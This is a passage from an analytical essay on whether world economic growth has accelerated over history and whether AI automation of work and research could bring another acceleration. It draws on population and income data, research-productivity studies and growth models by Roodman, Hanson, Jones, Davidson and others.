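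Zahid and colleagues object that cemeteries can be used to estimate birth rates but not death rates, and that growth depends on the small difference between them. By their calculation, a foraging population in which women have 4.11 children on average grows by 0.04% a year. With 4.15 children, it grows twice as fast. Some researchers think farming added about two births per woman, which would have made the population explode unless deaths rose almost as much. So a large rise in births could have come with a large rise in growth or hardly any.

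The results may also differ because they cover different lengths of time. Suppose the arrival of farming doubled a region's population within a few centuries, and growth then returned to its old rate. Over 7,000 years, that would add only 0.01 percentage points to average growth, about as much as the correction for lost material subtracts in Europe. *Amplitude of travelling front as inferred from 14C* finds 500 years of unusually high numbers, starting about 7,800 years ago, when farming was spreading across Europe. A temporary boom like this would be good evidence that farming supported more people, but it would not show that farming permanently raised the growth rate, which Hanson's farming mode requires.

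Population totals can also hide changes in each group. *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* (2025) models farmers and foragers separately for Denmark, Japan and Iberia, and estimates that there was initially about one farmer for every seven foragers. If foragers decline as farmers multiply, the total may change little for some time, as in Hanson's account of a small, fast-growing sector inside a larger economy.

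There are several reasons not to lean too heavily on the radiocarbon evidence:

- Farmers may leave more datable material per person than foragers do. Christiano distrusts the method for this reason when people are changing how they live and what they make.
- The correction for lost material matters. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers* so different? (2020) notes that it lowers estimates of growth over thousands of years, and that published rates don't all use the same averaging method.
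- A single worldwide rate may be too tidy. Freeman, Gil and colleagues (2024), in *A model of long-term population growth*, start from the observation that growth followed diverse paths in different regions, and offer a model to explain why.
- None of the growth rates above comes from China or India, and the record of growth in Wyoming and Colorado levels off around 4000 BCE, soon after Hanson's farming mode takes over.

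Genetic evidence does not settle the question either. Newberry cites a 2011 study that found population growth was five times faster after the invention of agriculture than in earlier expansions of foragers, but other genetic studies date the main expansion to before farming. Even the fivefold increase is far below the 246-fold increase in Hanson's model. The two aren't directly comparable, though, because the geneticists compared farmers with foragers whose numbers were expanding, while Hanson averaged over two million years that must have included many declines.

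### Whether growth was rising before 1750

If the industrial revolution was part of a longer acceleration, growth should have been rising for some time before it. World population grew by an estimated 0.10% a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.16% between 1500 and 1700 and 0.46% between 1700 and 1820. These figures suggest a gradual build-up followed by a surge, but the date of the surge is uncertain by a century or more because HYDE's margins of error allow anything from −0.12% to 0.46% for 1500–1700 and from 0.15% to 0.80% for 1700–1820.

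Income per head is a better guide to the change than population, which could also grow through new crops and newly cleared land. For some countries, historians can estimate income from wages and prices instead of assuming that people lived at subsistence level. The best series in Roodman's data is for France, with good coverage from 1280 onwards. It draws on work by Leonardo Ridolfi, who used primary sources such as records of building work on Chartres Cathedral. Amounts are in 2011 dollars.

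| Year | French income per head | Average growth since the row above, per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1300 | $1,469 | – |
| 1400 | $1,853 | 0.23 |
| 1500 | $1,748 | −0.06 |
| 1600 | $1,661 | −0.05 |
| 1700 | $1,748 | 0.05 |
| 1820 | $1,867 | 0.05 |
| 1870 | $3,086 | 1.0 |
| 1913 | $5,733 | 1.4 |

French people were less than 1% richer in 1820 than in 1400. The one large rise in income before 1820 came in the century of the Black Death, as Malthus's argument would predict, and about half of it disappeared over the next two centuries. Within fifty years of 1820, income rose by two thirds, and there is no sign in the earlier figures that this was about to happen.

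France is an imperfect test, though. Industry began in Britain, and both Britain and the Netherlands were richer than France by 1700, so growth could have been building up there while French incomes stood still. Technology can also improve while income per person stays flat, if population growth absorbs the gains. Still, the French series shows that one large economy near the frontier moved from almost no growth in income per person to about 1% a year without a long intermediate stage.

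Roodman's equation fits this pattern poorly. B is 0.95 when the equation is fitted to French income since 10,000 BCE, and 1.70 when it is fitted to world income per head. In both cases, more than half of the simulated histories reach infinity before 6600 BCE. Income was almost flat for so long, and then rose so fast, that no single power law with random shocks describes it well. Roodman considers the equation better suited to total output, because people can't reinvest income per head separately from population. Even so, the poor fit matters, because the industrial revolution's break with the past is clearest in income per head.

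### Why a close fit is not enough

Nielsen's straight lines and Hanson's curves share a weakness, because neither comes with an account of how the errors arise. Without a limit on the errors, a curve of any shape would fit the record.

Roodman's model includes chance, so he can test it more strictly. For each date, he calculates the range of outcomes the model allows given the previous estimate, and finds where the actual figure falls in that range. If the model is right, these positions should be spread evenly across the range, in no particular order.

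Roodman's preferred fit passes the first half of this test. The figures are spread evenly enough across their predicted ranges (p = 0.49), though he acknowledges that with only 35 data points the test could easily miss a problem. With yearly data after 1950, the model fails. The preferred fit does worse on the order of its misses, since chance would produce runs like these only about seven times in a thousand. The figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 sit steadily higher within their predicted ranges, and those after 1960 sit lower and lower.

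Roodman fitted the curve behind these results to the whole record, including the industrial revolution, so he ran a second test that predicted each figure using only earlier data. In that test, the first century of industrialisation stands out more. There was about a one-in-ten chance of a figure as high as the one for 1820, which would mean little if the next figures had returned to the middle of the range, but they were high too. Such a run would be surprising under a smooth power law with independent shocks, but expected if something had changed around the time of the industrial revolution.

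### Which disagreements the figures can settle

The figures are good enough to rule out a single exponential, and that conclusion doesn't depend on any one estimate being accurate. In Deevey's numbers, population grew by about 0.0003% a year between 1 million and 10,000 BCE. If the estimate for 1 million BCE is ten times too high, the rate is still below 0.0006%. Growth over the following ten thousand years was at least fifty times faster, whether measured from the atlas figures or the radiocarbon dates, and growth since 1820 has been faster than that by a similar factor.

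The estimates are also good enough to show that B is above zero on average over the whole record. Roodman checked this by lowering his output figures in proportion to HYDE's margins of error, which cut the oldest to 37% of their original value and hardly changed the modern ones. B fell from 0.55 to 0.49. When he instead raised the oldest figures 2.7-fold, B rose to 0.62. The median date at which projected output becomes infinite moved by no more than four years. However, he shifted all the ancient figures in the same direction, which leaves the growth rates between them almost unchanged. The test is therefore little help in judging the effect of errors that make one century's figure too high and another's too low, the kind that could create a false acceleration within the farming era or hide a real one.

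For that reason, we can't tell from the data whether the growth rate was roughly constant among farmers, as Hanson assumes, or rose slowly with the size of the economy. We also can't tell whether the first great acceleration came from farming or from the warmer climate that preceded it. More radiocarbon dates, especially from Asia, might reduce the uncertainty on both questions.

The evidence on industry favours an episode of unusually fast change over a smooth curve with random noise. That counts against the simplest version of the continuous reading, but it doesn't help to choose between the steps and separate-causes readings, since both allow for such an episode. Those two readings differ over whether the same kind of process produced both the farming and industrial accelerations, and even perfect historical figures would provide only two cases for judging that.

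## Why growth stopped accelerating after about 1960

The figures since 1950 are the most reliable in the record, and they show growth speeding up for two decades and then slowing. World output grew by 5% a year in the 1960s, faster than in any decade since. Population growth peaked at about the same time. The rates below, in per cent a year, come from Roodman's series.

| Period | World output | Population | Output per head |
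|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 1950–1960 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 1960–1970 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 1970–1980 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 1990–2000 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 2000–2019 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

Output grew almost sevenfold between 1965 and 2019. Under a power law with a scale effect (B) of 0.55, the growth rate should therefore have nearly tripled, from 5% to about 14% a year. Since 2019, output has instead grown by about 3% a year.

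That comparison is a little unfair, because the 1960s were a boom. The curve Roodman fitted to the whole record implies growth of about 2% a year for an economy the size of the world's in 1960, 3.4% for 1980 and 7% for 2019. Actual growth was therefore well above the curve's rate after the Second World War, matched it around 1980, and has mostly been below it since. This is why the figures from 1960 onwards fall lower and lower within the ranges his model predicts. They are also low compared with his predictions when he predicts each one from earlier data alone.

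Part of the boom came from countries catching up by copying others. Roodman distinguishes this from growth at the technological frontier, which depends on new inventions and is the only kind that can continue indefinitely. French income per head grew by 4% a year between 1950 and 1970, by 2% between 1970 and 2000, and by 0.5% between 2000 and 2009, a period that ended in a financial crisis. American output per head has grown fairly steadily since 1820, so growth at the frontier was accelerating little by 1960. World growth seems to have risen until then largely because population was growing faster and more countries were industrialising, and neither trend could continue forever.

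### How the old forecasts did

Von Foerster's formula for world population, which reaches infinity on 13 November 2026, gives about 1.7 trillion people for early October of that year, when the actual number is a little over 8 billion.

The forecast took a long time to fail, though. Population did leave the curve soon after 1960, but at first it rose above it. (Populations are in billions.)

| Year | Von Foerster's curve | Actual population | Difference |
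|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | +8% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | +12% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | +6% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 | −13% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 6.9 | −39% |
| 2019 | 24.8 | 7.6 | −69% |

In the mid-1970s, population growth fell below the rate the curve required, but total population stayed above the curve until about 1993. The follow-up articles listed in Stuart Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* reflect this. James Serrin asked in 1975 whether doomsday was on target, and Umpleby titled his 1987 article *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*.

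The hyperbola stayed close to the actual population for a long time, but a plain exponential would have been more accurate. A forecaster who in 1960 had extended the growth rate of the 1950s would have been within 2% of the actual population in both 1975 and 1987, 5% too high in 2000 and 19% too high in 2019. The hyperbola was further off at all four dates, so its acceleration did not improve the forecast.

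Von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. Time (1960) reported that he wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population at a chosen level, and suggested heavy taxes on families with more than two children. He thought this would get harder because the gap between birth and death rates was widening. Population growth began to slow within about fifteen years, without any worldwide scheme of this kind. Roodman cites United Nations figures showing that average births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

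Hanson's preferred fit, the CES version, puts the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2020. At the midpoint, the growth rate should be the average of the farming mode's 0.08% a year and the industrial mode's 11%, which is about 5.5%. Actual growth around that date was about 3%. The pandemic makes 2020 a poor year for a test, but growth also fell short over a longer period. Output grew about 2.4-fold between 2000 and 2025, while his parameters imply 3.8-fold.

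Some of the gap arises because his data seem to include an allowance for better and more varied goods, which raises growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year. Even without that allowance, his fit implies growth of about 4.6% a year from 2000 to 2025, but actual growth was 3.5%, so it still predicted too much acceleration.

The sum of four exponentials, which Hanson liked less, gave a better forecast. After the same correction, it implies growth of about 3.8% a year. In that model, industry had nearly reached its full growth rate by 2000, so the forecast was that growth would continue at about the same rate. Its success is evidence that growth has been steady, but doesn't show that a faster mode will follow.

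### Output no longer turns into people

In *1960*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander offers one explanation of the break. The essay grew out of a conversation with Paul Christiano and starts from the same feedback loop between people and ideas that Kremer tested.

In his account, total output stayed on its long-run trend through the industrial revolution. But from about 1650, technology in England began to raise output faster than the population could grow, so part of the gain went into higher incomes. Machines did some of the work that a larger population would have done, but a tractor can only do farm work, whereas the extra people would also have invented things. Then, as incomes rose further, couples began having fewer children than they could afford to feed. Growth stopped accelerating around 1900 in Britain and around 1960 in the world as a whole, a change he calls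 the cancellation of the singularity.

The dates fit the population figures well, and the explanation has the advantage that one mechanism accounts for both the acceleration and its end. Alexander labels the essay very speculative and admits that his view of the industrial revolution depends on judging transformed graphs by eye and dismissing a lot of outliers. But the argument about what happened after 1960 depends only on the loop and the fact that richer people stopped having more children.

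A larger gap in the explanation is that most people aren't inventors, and the number of researchers has grown much faster than population since 1960. If ideas depend on researchers, the supply of ideas should have kept accelerating after the birth rate fell. Alexander notices this and suggests that the easiest discoveries have been used up, which has roughly offset the rising share of people in research. The claim that the easiest discoveries have been used up needs separate evidence.

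### More researchers, less from each

The evidence most economists cite is from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They begin with an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures American economic growth by growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't account for. It calculates an effective number of researchers by dividing investment in research, software and other intellectual products by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. Research productivity is growth divided by this number.

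From the 1930s to the early 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, and research productivity fell 41-fold. Most of that fall reflects the rise in effort. If 23 times as much research effort had produced the same growth as before, research productivity would have fallen 23-fold. The rest of the fall reflects a drop of a bit less than half in growth itself. Between the 1960s and the 2000s alone, research productivity fell eightfold. The usual summary is that research productivity halves about every 13 years, a figure that *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) repeats in a review of the dispute.

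National totals could mislead. Perhaps researchers are as productive as ever within each product line, but the economy has many more lines, so each gets a small share of the total effort. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at particular technologies:

- The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, a regularity known as Moore's Law. Keeping that up took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by 6.8% a year.
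- For yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, it fell by about 5% a year.
- For deaths from cancer and heart disease, the decline was similar.
- Among firms listed on American stock markets, it fell in more than 85% of the sample, by about 10% a year on average. They regard these data as weaker than the case studies.

Economy-wide totals show the same decline. This suggests that replacing old technologies with new ones, as electricity followed steam, has not fully offset the diminishing returns within each technology. If it had, a steady number of researchers should have kept the whole economy growing steadily.

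The result depends on counting an idea as a fixed percentage improvement. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. If productivity rises by constant amounts, as Philippon argues, a researcher who adds the same amount every year will appear to be getting worse by this measure. The figures therefore aren't evidence that scientists are becoming less able or that science is running out of discoveries, though exponential growth still requires ever more researchers.

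Whether the decline in research productivity continues depends partly on its causes. One is that later inventors have to learn more before they can invent something new. Bloom and colleagues cite work by the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors' age at their first patent has risen and that research teams have grown. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* lists politicised research and rigid hierarchies as further causes, though it notes that few people have studied their effects. Better institutions could reverse politicisation and rigidity, but could only partly relieve the growing burden of learning.

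The decline may also be recent. Roodman converts his estimate of B into a figure for how technological progress affects the yield of further research. Over the twelve thousand years of his preferred series, a 1% advance in technology raises the yield by about 0.2%, with a standard error of 0.18, so he can't distinguish the effect from zero. For the United States since 1930, he finds that the same advance lowers the yield by about 3%. I would put more weight on the modern figure, because the long-run one comes from a one-variable model of a much more complicated economy. Still, if ideas had always become harder to find at the modern rate, it would be hard to explain how growth ever accelerated.

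### Why steady growth needs an explanation

The simplest growth models make productivity growth proportional to the number of researchers. A constant number then gives constant growth, but a 23-fold increase should have raised growth 23-fold, which plainly didn't happen. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, uses a version that allows for harder ideas:

growth rate of A = α × N^λ × A^(−β)

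Here A is the level of technology, N is the number of people producing ideas, and α is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth is steady only if N^λ and A^β rise at the same rate, which means

growth rate of A = λ × (growth rate of N) / β

Steady growth in this model doesn't require a coincidence. If technology advances faster than the formula allows, ideas get harder more quickly than researchers multiply, and growth slows until the two are back in balance. If it advances more slowly, growth picks up. With λ = 1 and β = 3, values that Jones takes from the work with Bloom, research effort growing by 4.3% a year sustains productivity growth of about 1.4%. (Since β comes from the same American data, the realistic result isn't independent support for the model.)

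The number of researchers can grow faster than the population for a long time if a rising share of people do research. This explains how growth in American output per head could stay steady while population growth fell, which seemed to count against Jones's view that population growth sustains growth in output per head.

Roodman's model with several inputs helps show why the two causes of the slowdown matter together. In his illustrative economy, if extra output leads to extra people, research yields must fall by 9% for each 1% advance in technology to stop growth from accelerating. If population grows at its own pace regardless of output, a fall of only about 1.6% is enough. He estimates the fall in the United States at 3%, so in this model falling research yields stop the acceleration only once extra output no longer leads to extra people. With population growing by 1% a year, output growth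 then settles at about 2.1% a year. Several of the values behind these numbers are rough guesses, so the thresholds are only illustrative.

### Whether steady growth can last

Alexander expects the growth rate to stay roughly flat if population also stays roughly flat. Roodman says anybody looking at recent decades would naturally make a similar forecast, in which population growth slows, poorer countries finish catching up, and world growth converges to 2.5% a year or less.

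Holden Karnofsky has pointed out that even 2% growth can't last another 10,000 years, about as long as people have farmed. It would multiply output by 10^86. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to support a million economies the size of today's. That is hard to take seriously, even though value isn't proportional to matter and people may find ways to get far more out of each atom. The argument is strong against permanent steady growth, but it is a weak guide to this century, because 500 years of 2% growth would multiply output about 20,000-fold, which is not obviously impossible. The calculation also doesn't show whether steady growth will end in a boom, a collapse or a gradual slowdown.

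The case for a slowdown is that the share of people in research cannot keep rising forever. If research effort has to grow by 4.3% a year and the workforce stops growing, that share must double every 16 years or so. Starting from 2.5%, roughly the share of world output now spent on research, it would reach 100% in under 90 years. In For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, Leopold Aschenbrenner highlights a rough calculation in which temporary changes of this sort account for 1.7 percentage points of America's 2% yearly growth since the 1950s.

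The workforce may also shrink. A stable population needs slightly more than two births per woman, but Jones cites United Nations figures of 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. He models a world population that falls by 1% a year. In the simple model, where ideas don't get harder to find, income per person starts out growing by 1% a year and levels off at 2.7 times its current level. When ideas do get harder to find, it levels off only 60% to 90% above today's level, and half of that gain arrives within about 50 to 75 years. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, because living standards stagnate while the population shrinks towards zero.

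The table applies his equation, with λ = 1 and β = 3, to different paths for the number of people producing ideas. Income per person starts at 1 and grows by 1% a year at first.

| Number of people producing ideas | Income after 100 years | Growth by then | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 3% a year | 2.7 | 1% | Steady growth of 1% |
| Grows 1% a year | 1.8 | 0.44% | Steady growth of 0.33% |
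| Constant | 1.6 | 0.25% | Ever slower growth, with no ceiling |
| Shrinks 1% a year | 1.4 | 0.13% | A ceiling at 1.6 |

The disagreement between Alexander and Jones about a constant population therefore depends on the value of β. If β is zero, a constant population can keep growth constant forever. If β is 3, income takes about 230 years to double and almost 1,900 more to double again. The evidence on research productivity favours Jones, at least for the past century.

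His population forecast is less secure. Jones himself mentions groups with very high birth rates that could eventually make up a large part of the population, such as Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, which has more than seven children per woman. For a while, new researchers could also come from the many talented people in China and India, and the many talented women in most countries, who never had the chance to do research. Bringing them in would delay a slowdown, perhaps by decades, but it can happen only once.

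Growth figures from the next few years probably won't settle the question, because a decline from 1% to 0.25% over a century is hard to detect among booms and recessions. Bloom and colleagues note that economists already disagree over whether weak growth after 2008 was a lingering effect of the financial crisis or a sign of slower technological progress.

Unless something replaces human researchers, growth seems unlikely to accelerate again. A higher birth rate could restart the old loop, but people take two decades to grow up, and birth rates have so far fallen as societies have become richer. A new acceleration would need another way to turn output into ideas. Alexander suggests AI, because money could then buy more researchers directly.

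## The case that AI would bring another acceleration

A richer country can buy more machines and train more scientists, but it can't buy more people. The main argument for another acceleration is that AI would remove this limit. If machines could do people's work, including research, the economy could again turn extra output into extra workers, and so into still more output and ideas.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) sets out the argument at length. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, describes a scenario in which output would pay for more AI systems, much as it once fed more people. By default, he expects that growth would then speed up, as it did until the feedback between ideas and people broke down around 1880.

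To bring another acceleration, AI would have to replace people in most jobs, including scientific research, starting businesses and running factories, according to Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). He gives the example of a billion good laptops, which would raise world output if they went to the people who most needed them. Once there were ten billion, another billion would add very little, because nobody would be left to use them. But if AI systems could use a laptop as well as a person can, more laptops would still be worth making.

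### Replacing people in the equations

A standard description of today's economy is

output = A × K^c × L^(1−c)

where A is the level of technology, K is capital (machines, buildings and so on) and L is labour. In rich countries c is about 0.3, so doubling capital alone raises output by only 23%. If machines can do all the work, K includes the machine workers too, and L drops out:

output = A × K^c

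The exponent c is now much higher. It would be 1 if doubling the number of factories and machine workers doubled output. It's below 1 if output also depends on things nobody can make more of, such as land.

Research changes in the same way. In Jones's equation from the previous section, the growth of technology depended on the number of people producing ideas. Let R stand instead for the machine research that a fixed share of output can buy:

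growth rate of A = α × R^λ × A^(−β)

As before, λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Suppose that output, capital and machine research all grow at the same steady rate, g.

- For technology to grow steadily too, R^λ and A^β must rise at the same rate, so technology grows at (λ/β) × g.
- By the production function, output grows at the growth rate of technology plus c × g.
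- Together these give g = (λ/β + c) × g.

Unless growth is zero, this is possible only if c + λ/β is exactly 1. If the sum is greater than 1, a 1% increase in capital and research eventually raises output by more than 1%, which pays for a larger increase in the next round, and growth accelerates without limit. If the sum is less than 1, each increase is smaller than the last and growth fades.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at the research group Epoch AI, derive the same condition in different notation in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They take λ/β to be about 0.32, based on Bloom and colleagues' work on American research productivity, so growth accelerates if c is above 0.68. In today's economy c is about 0.3, well below that threshold, which fits the steady growth of the past century. An economy run entirely by machines would be above it unless land and other fixed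 inputs mattered far more than they seem to now.

The argument therefore already allows for ideas getting harder to find. It needs only that machine research can multiply faster than the difficulty does.

### Just below and just above the threshold

The condition can also be written in terms of the scale effect, B. If capital stays in proportion to output, the production function makes A proportional to output to the power 1 − c. Substituting this into the idea equation gives a growth rate proportional to output to the power

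B = λ − β × (1 − c)

Jones uses λ = 1 and β = 3, which makes B equal to 3c − 2 and puts the threshold at c = 0.667. The table shows what happens to economies that all start out growing at 3% a year.

| c | B | Growth after 40 years | Growth after 100 years | Growth reaches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | −0.05 | 2.8% | 2.6% | never |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 3.4% | 4.3% | after 300 years |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 19% | past the singularity | after 43 years |

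The first two economies are on opposite sides of the threshold, but they would be hard to tell apart for a generation or more. Growth in an economy above the threshold will eventually explode, but what happens this century depends on how far above it the economy is.

The fastest growth rates in the table are also too optimistic. Capital in rich countries is worth roughly three years of output. For it to grow by 30% a year, people would have to invest about 90% of output, plus whatever was needed to replace worn-out capital. At ordinary investment rates, growth would take longer to reach 30% unless machines became much cheaper.

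### How much people would have to hand over

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, ask whether growth could explode if people still did some of the work. They treat production and research as collections of tasks, each done either by people or by capital. They distinguish a Type I explosion, in which the growth rate rises without bound but output is finite at every date, from a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date.

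Automating all production but not research can give Type I. Output is then A × K. If people invest a share s of it and a share d of capital wears out each year, output grows at

growth rate of A + s × A − d

Suppose that every production task is automated, machine workers cost as much as ordinary capital, and technology improves at its usual pace of 1% a year. If capital is worth three years of output at first, people invest 25% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, growth rises slowly, from 4.3% a year at the start to about 13% after 70 years and 29% after 140.

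Type II needs automation in research, though not necessarily of every task. Aghion and colleagues work out a condition for the Cobb–Douglas case, where the elasticity of substitution is 1. If c is the share of production tasks that capital does and b is the share of research tasks it does, the simplest version is

[1 / (1 − c)] × [b / β] > 1

In the numerical example, machines do half of the tasks in both production and research. With β at 0.5 and ordinary effects of technology on output, the left-hand side is 2, and output becomes infinite in finite time. If β is 3, the left-hand side is only 1/3, and there is no explosion. An explosion would then require machines to do 90% of research tasks if they did 70% of production tasks, or 60% of research tasks if they did 80% of production tasks. Automating research alone would not be enough, because with c at 0.3 and b at 1, the left-hand side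 is only about 0.48.

This matters because people often expect AI to take over research before most physical work. In a footnote on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky says he thinks fully automating research would be enough for explosive growth, even without fully automating production. In this model, automating research alone does not produce explosive growth if research productivity matches the American average. Karnofsky could still be right if an enormous increase in research effort produced a long but temporary burst of fast growth, or if ideas are easier to find in the fields where AI would do most of its research.

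These results also assume an elasticity of substitution of 1. Aghion and colleagues consider values below 1 more natural, partly because a value above 1 in research would make growth explode through ordinary investment, even without AI. With a value below 1, growth explodes only if every task is automated, and the main objection to the argument rests on this requirement.

### Workers that keep getting cheaper

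Growth could also become much faster without accelerating forever. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 2001) describes an economy that moves from one steady growth rate to another about ten times higher. Hanson assumed diminishing returns to all inputs combined so that growth would not explode and the estimate would be conservative.

In his model, the exponents in the production function are 0.25 for labour, 0.02 for computers and 0.5 for all other capital. Population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology by 1%, while the price of computers halves every two years, a continuous fall of about 35% a year. Steady growth is then

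(technology growth + labour exponent × population growth + computer exponent × rate of price fall) / (1 − capital exponent − computer exponent)

At first computers only help workers, and the formula gives growth of (1 + 0.4 + 0.7) / 0.48, or about 4.3% a year. Once machines can replace workers, labour's exponent of 0.25 passes to computers. Growth then rises to (1 + 9.4) / 0.23, or 45% a year, so the economy doubles every 18 months. Most of the increase comes from shifting a quarter of production from labour, which grows slowly, to computers, whose price is falling fast.

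Keeping some jobs for people wouldn't change this much. If customers insist on human service for some things, so that labour's exponent falls to 0.05 instead of zero, the doubling time is 27 months. (The Cobb–Douglas form makes this result milder than it would be if the human jobs were essential and hard to replace.)

The machine population grows as Malthus described, until a worker's wage only just covers the cost of making another machine worker. That cost keeps falling, and human wages fall with it, possibly below what a person needs to live. People's incomes could still rise quickly, but only if they owned a constant share of the capital.

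Hanson also tries a version in which technology improves through production experience, starting from the same 16-year doubling time. Lowering labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time to 13 months, and at 0.24 the model no longer has a steady growth rate. Such small changes have large effects because the model assumes that experience makes computers cheaper very quickly. A change from 0.25 to 0.24 means that machines have taken over about 4% of what workers contributed. Computers have probably taken over more than that since 2001 without any takeoff, so this version seems too sensitive to be a useful guide to growth.

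Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar result without any technological progress. In their second argument, the economy invests in ordinary capital and digital workers, and growth depends on what it costs to make a digital worker as productive as an average American one. They find that growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost per digital worker < $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output invested. To estimate the cost, they assume that an AI would need about as much computing as the human brain, which they put at 10^15 operations a second. At the hardware prices of 2023, that comes to about $15,000. An investment share of 20%, normal in Western countries, would then be just enough for 30% growth. Delays of a few years between investing and getting the new workers lower the figure only slightly.

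The result is sensitive to the cost, however. With 20% of output invested, their formula implies growth of about 6% a year at a cost of $150,000 and 10% at $75,000, before subtracting wear. The $15,000 covers computing and electricity but not a robot body. If a body added $60,000, growth would be 10% instead of 30%. The economy could still expand very quickly by having robots build more robots.

This also explains why growth rises so slowly in the example where output is A × K. A dollar of capital there produces about 33 cents of output a year, compared with about $1.50 in the example with $15,000 digital workers. So a large acceleration in the near future depends on machine workers being cheap as well as capable.

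In their third argument, automation causes a surge in growth that may be temporary. If AI took over most jobs within a decade and output rose tenfold as a result, growth would average about 26% a year over that decade, even if it then returned to normal. They count growth as explosive in any year when output is at least 30% above its previous peak, which excludes a rapid recovery from a crash.

### Automating AI research first

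Recent work concentrates on research into AI itself, where the feedback could be stronger than in the economy as a whole. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better systems, which add to it further. The loop could run on software alone, without new factories, because a more efficient program lets the same chips run more copies of an AI researcher.

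In the notation used above, software research effort is the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If the number of chips is fixed, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to efficiency to the power λ − β, so it rises only if λ/β is above 1. Erdil and Besiroglu use a value of one third for the American economy, so the case for a software explosion depends on ideas being much easier to find in AI research than on average.

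*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, by the research organisation Forethought, considers three feedback loops. It puts the odds that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress without the others at about 50%. The odds are 65% for the loop in which AI improves chip technology and 80% for the one in which AI helps to produce more chips. The order makes sense, because making more chips of an existing design requires new factories but few new ideas. The chip-production loop is also the slowest to start, since factories take years to build. These estimates are judgements based on qualitative arguments, and they concern progress in AI, not growth in world output.

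*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such loops in a single model. Progress in one research field helps others, and higher output pays for more research in every field. Growth explodes if the two effects together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

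That result is far more dramatic than the one from Aghion and colleagues' model, where fully automating research while automating little else falls well short. Part of the difference must come from giving AI its own, much faster rate of progress instead of the economy-wide average. No model is reliable close to its own singularity, so the six years should be read as showing how strong the loops could be if recent trends in AI continue. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result, as long as tasks are automated fast enough.

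*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) questions an assumption behind many of these models, that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. That assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of computing on those tasks. Greater efficiency, like growth in the population of AI researchers, speeds up the tasks AI can already do, but people must still do the rest until capability improves. An explosion may therefore stall even if it looks inevitable from the number of AI researchers alone.

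*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also distinguishes self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs, from an intelligence explosion, in which AI capabilities become infinite in finite time (the equivalent of Type II). A feedback loop can exist without either, and the paper notes that AI has long had feedback loops. Shortages of people, computing or data could break the loop, but higher output could pay for more computing and data collection.

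Even unlimited improvement in AI would not automatically carry over to the whole economy. Aghion and colleagues consider an AI whose intelligence explodes while physical tasks remain essential. In that case, output explodes only if the AI also makes those tasks vastly more productive.

### From spending on AI to output

Most of the models above assume that AI can do a given share of tasks and then work out what follows. *GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, tries to derive that share from spending. It has three parts:

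- Investment in chips, data centres and research produces "effective compute", a measure that combines the amount of computing with improvements in algorithms.
- Effective compute used in training determines which tasks AI can do, and effective compute used in running the systems determines how many digital workers are available for them.
- Automated tasks, human labour and ordinary capital produce output, some of which goes back into AI.

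This model connects the timing of an acceleration to investment decisions, which simpler models leave out. Building chips or factories faster costs more, and the model can include a fixed input such as land. Users can choose how easily AI work replaces human work and how much computing full automation would require. They can also choose between two extremes, in which displaced workers either all move to the remaining tasks or all leave the workforce.

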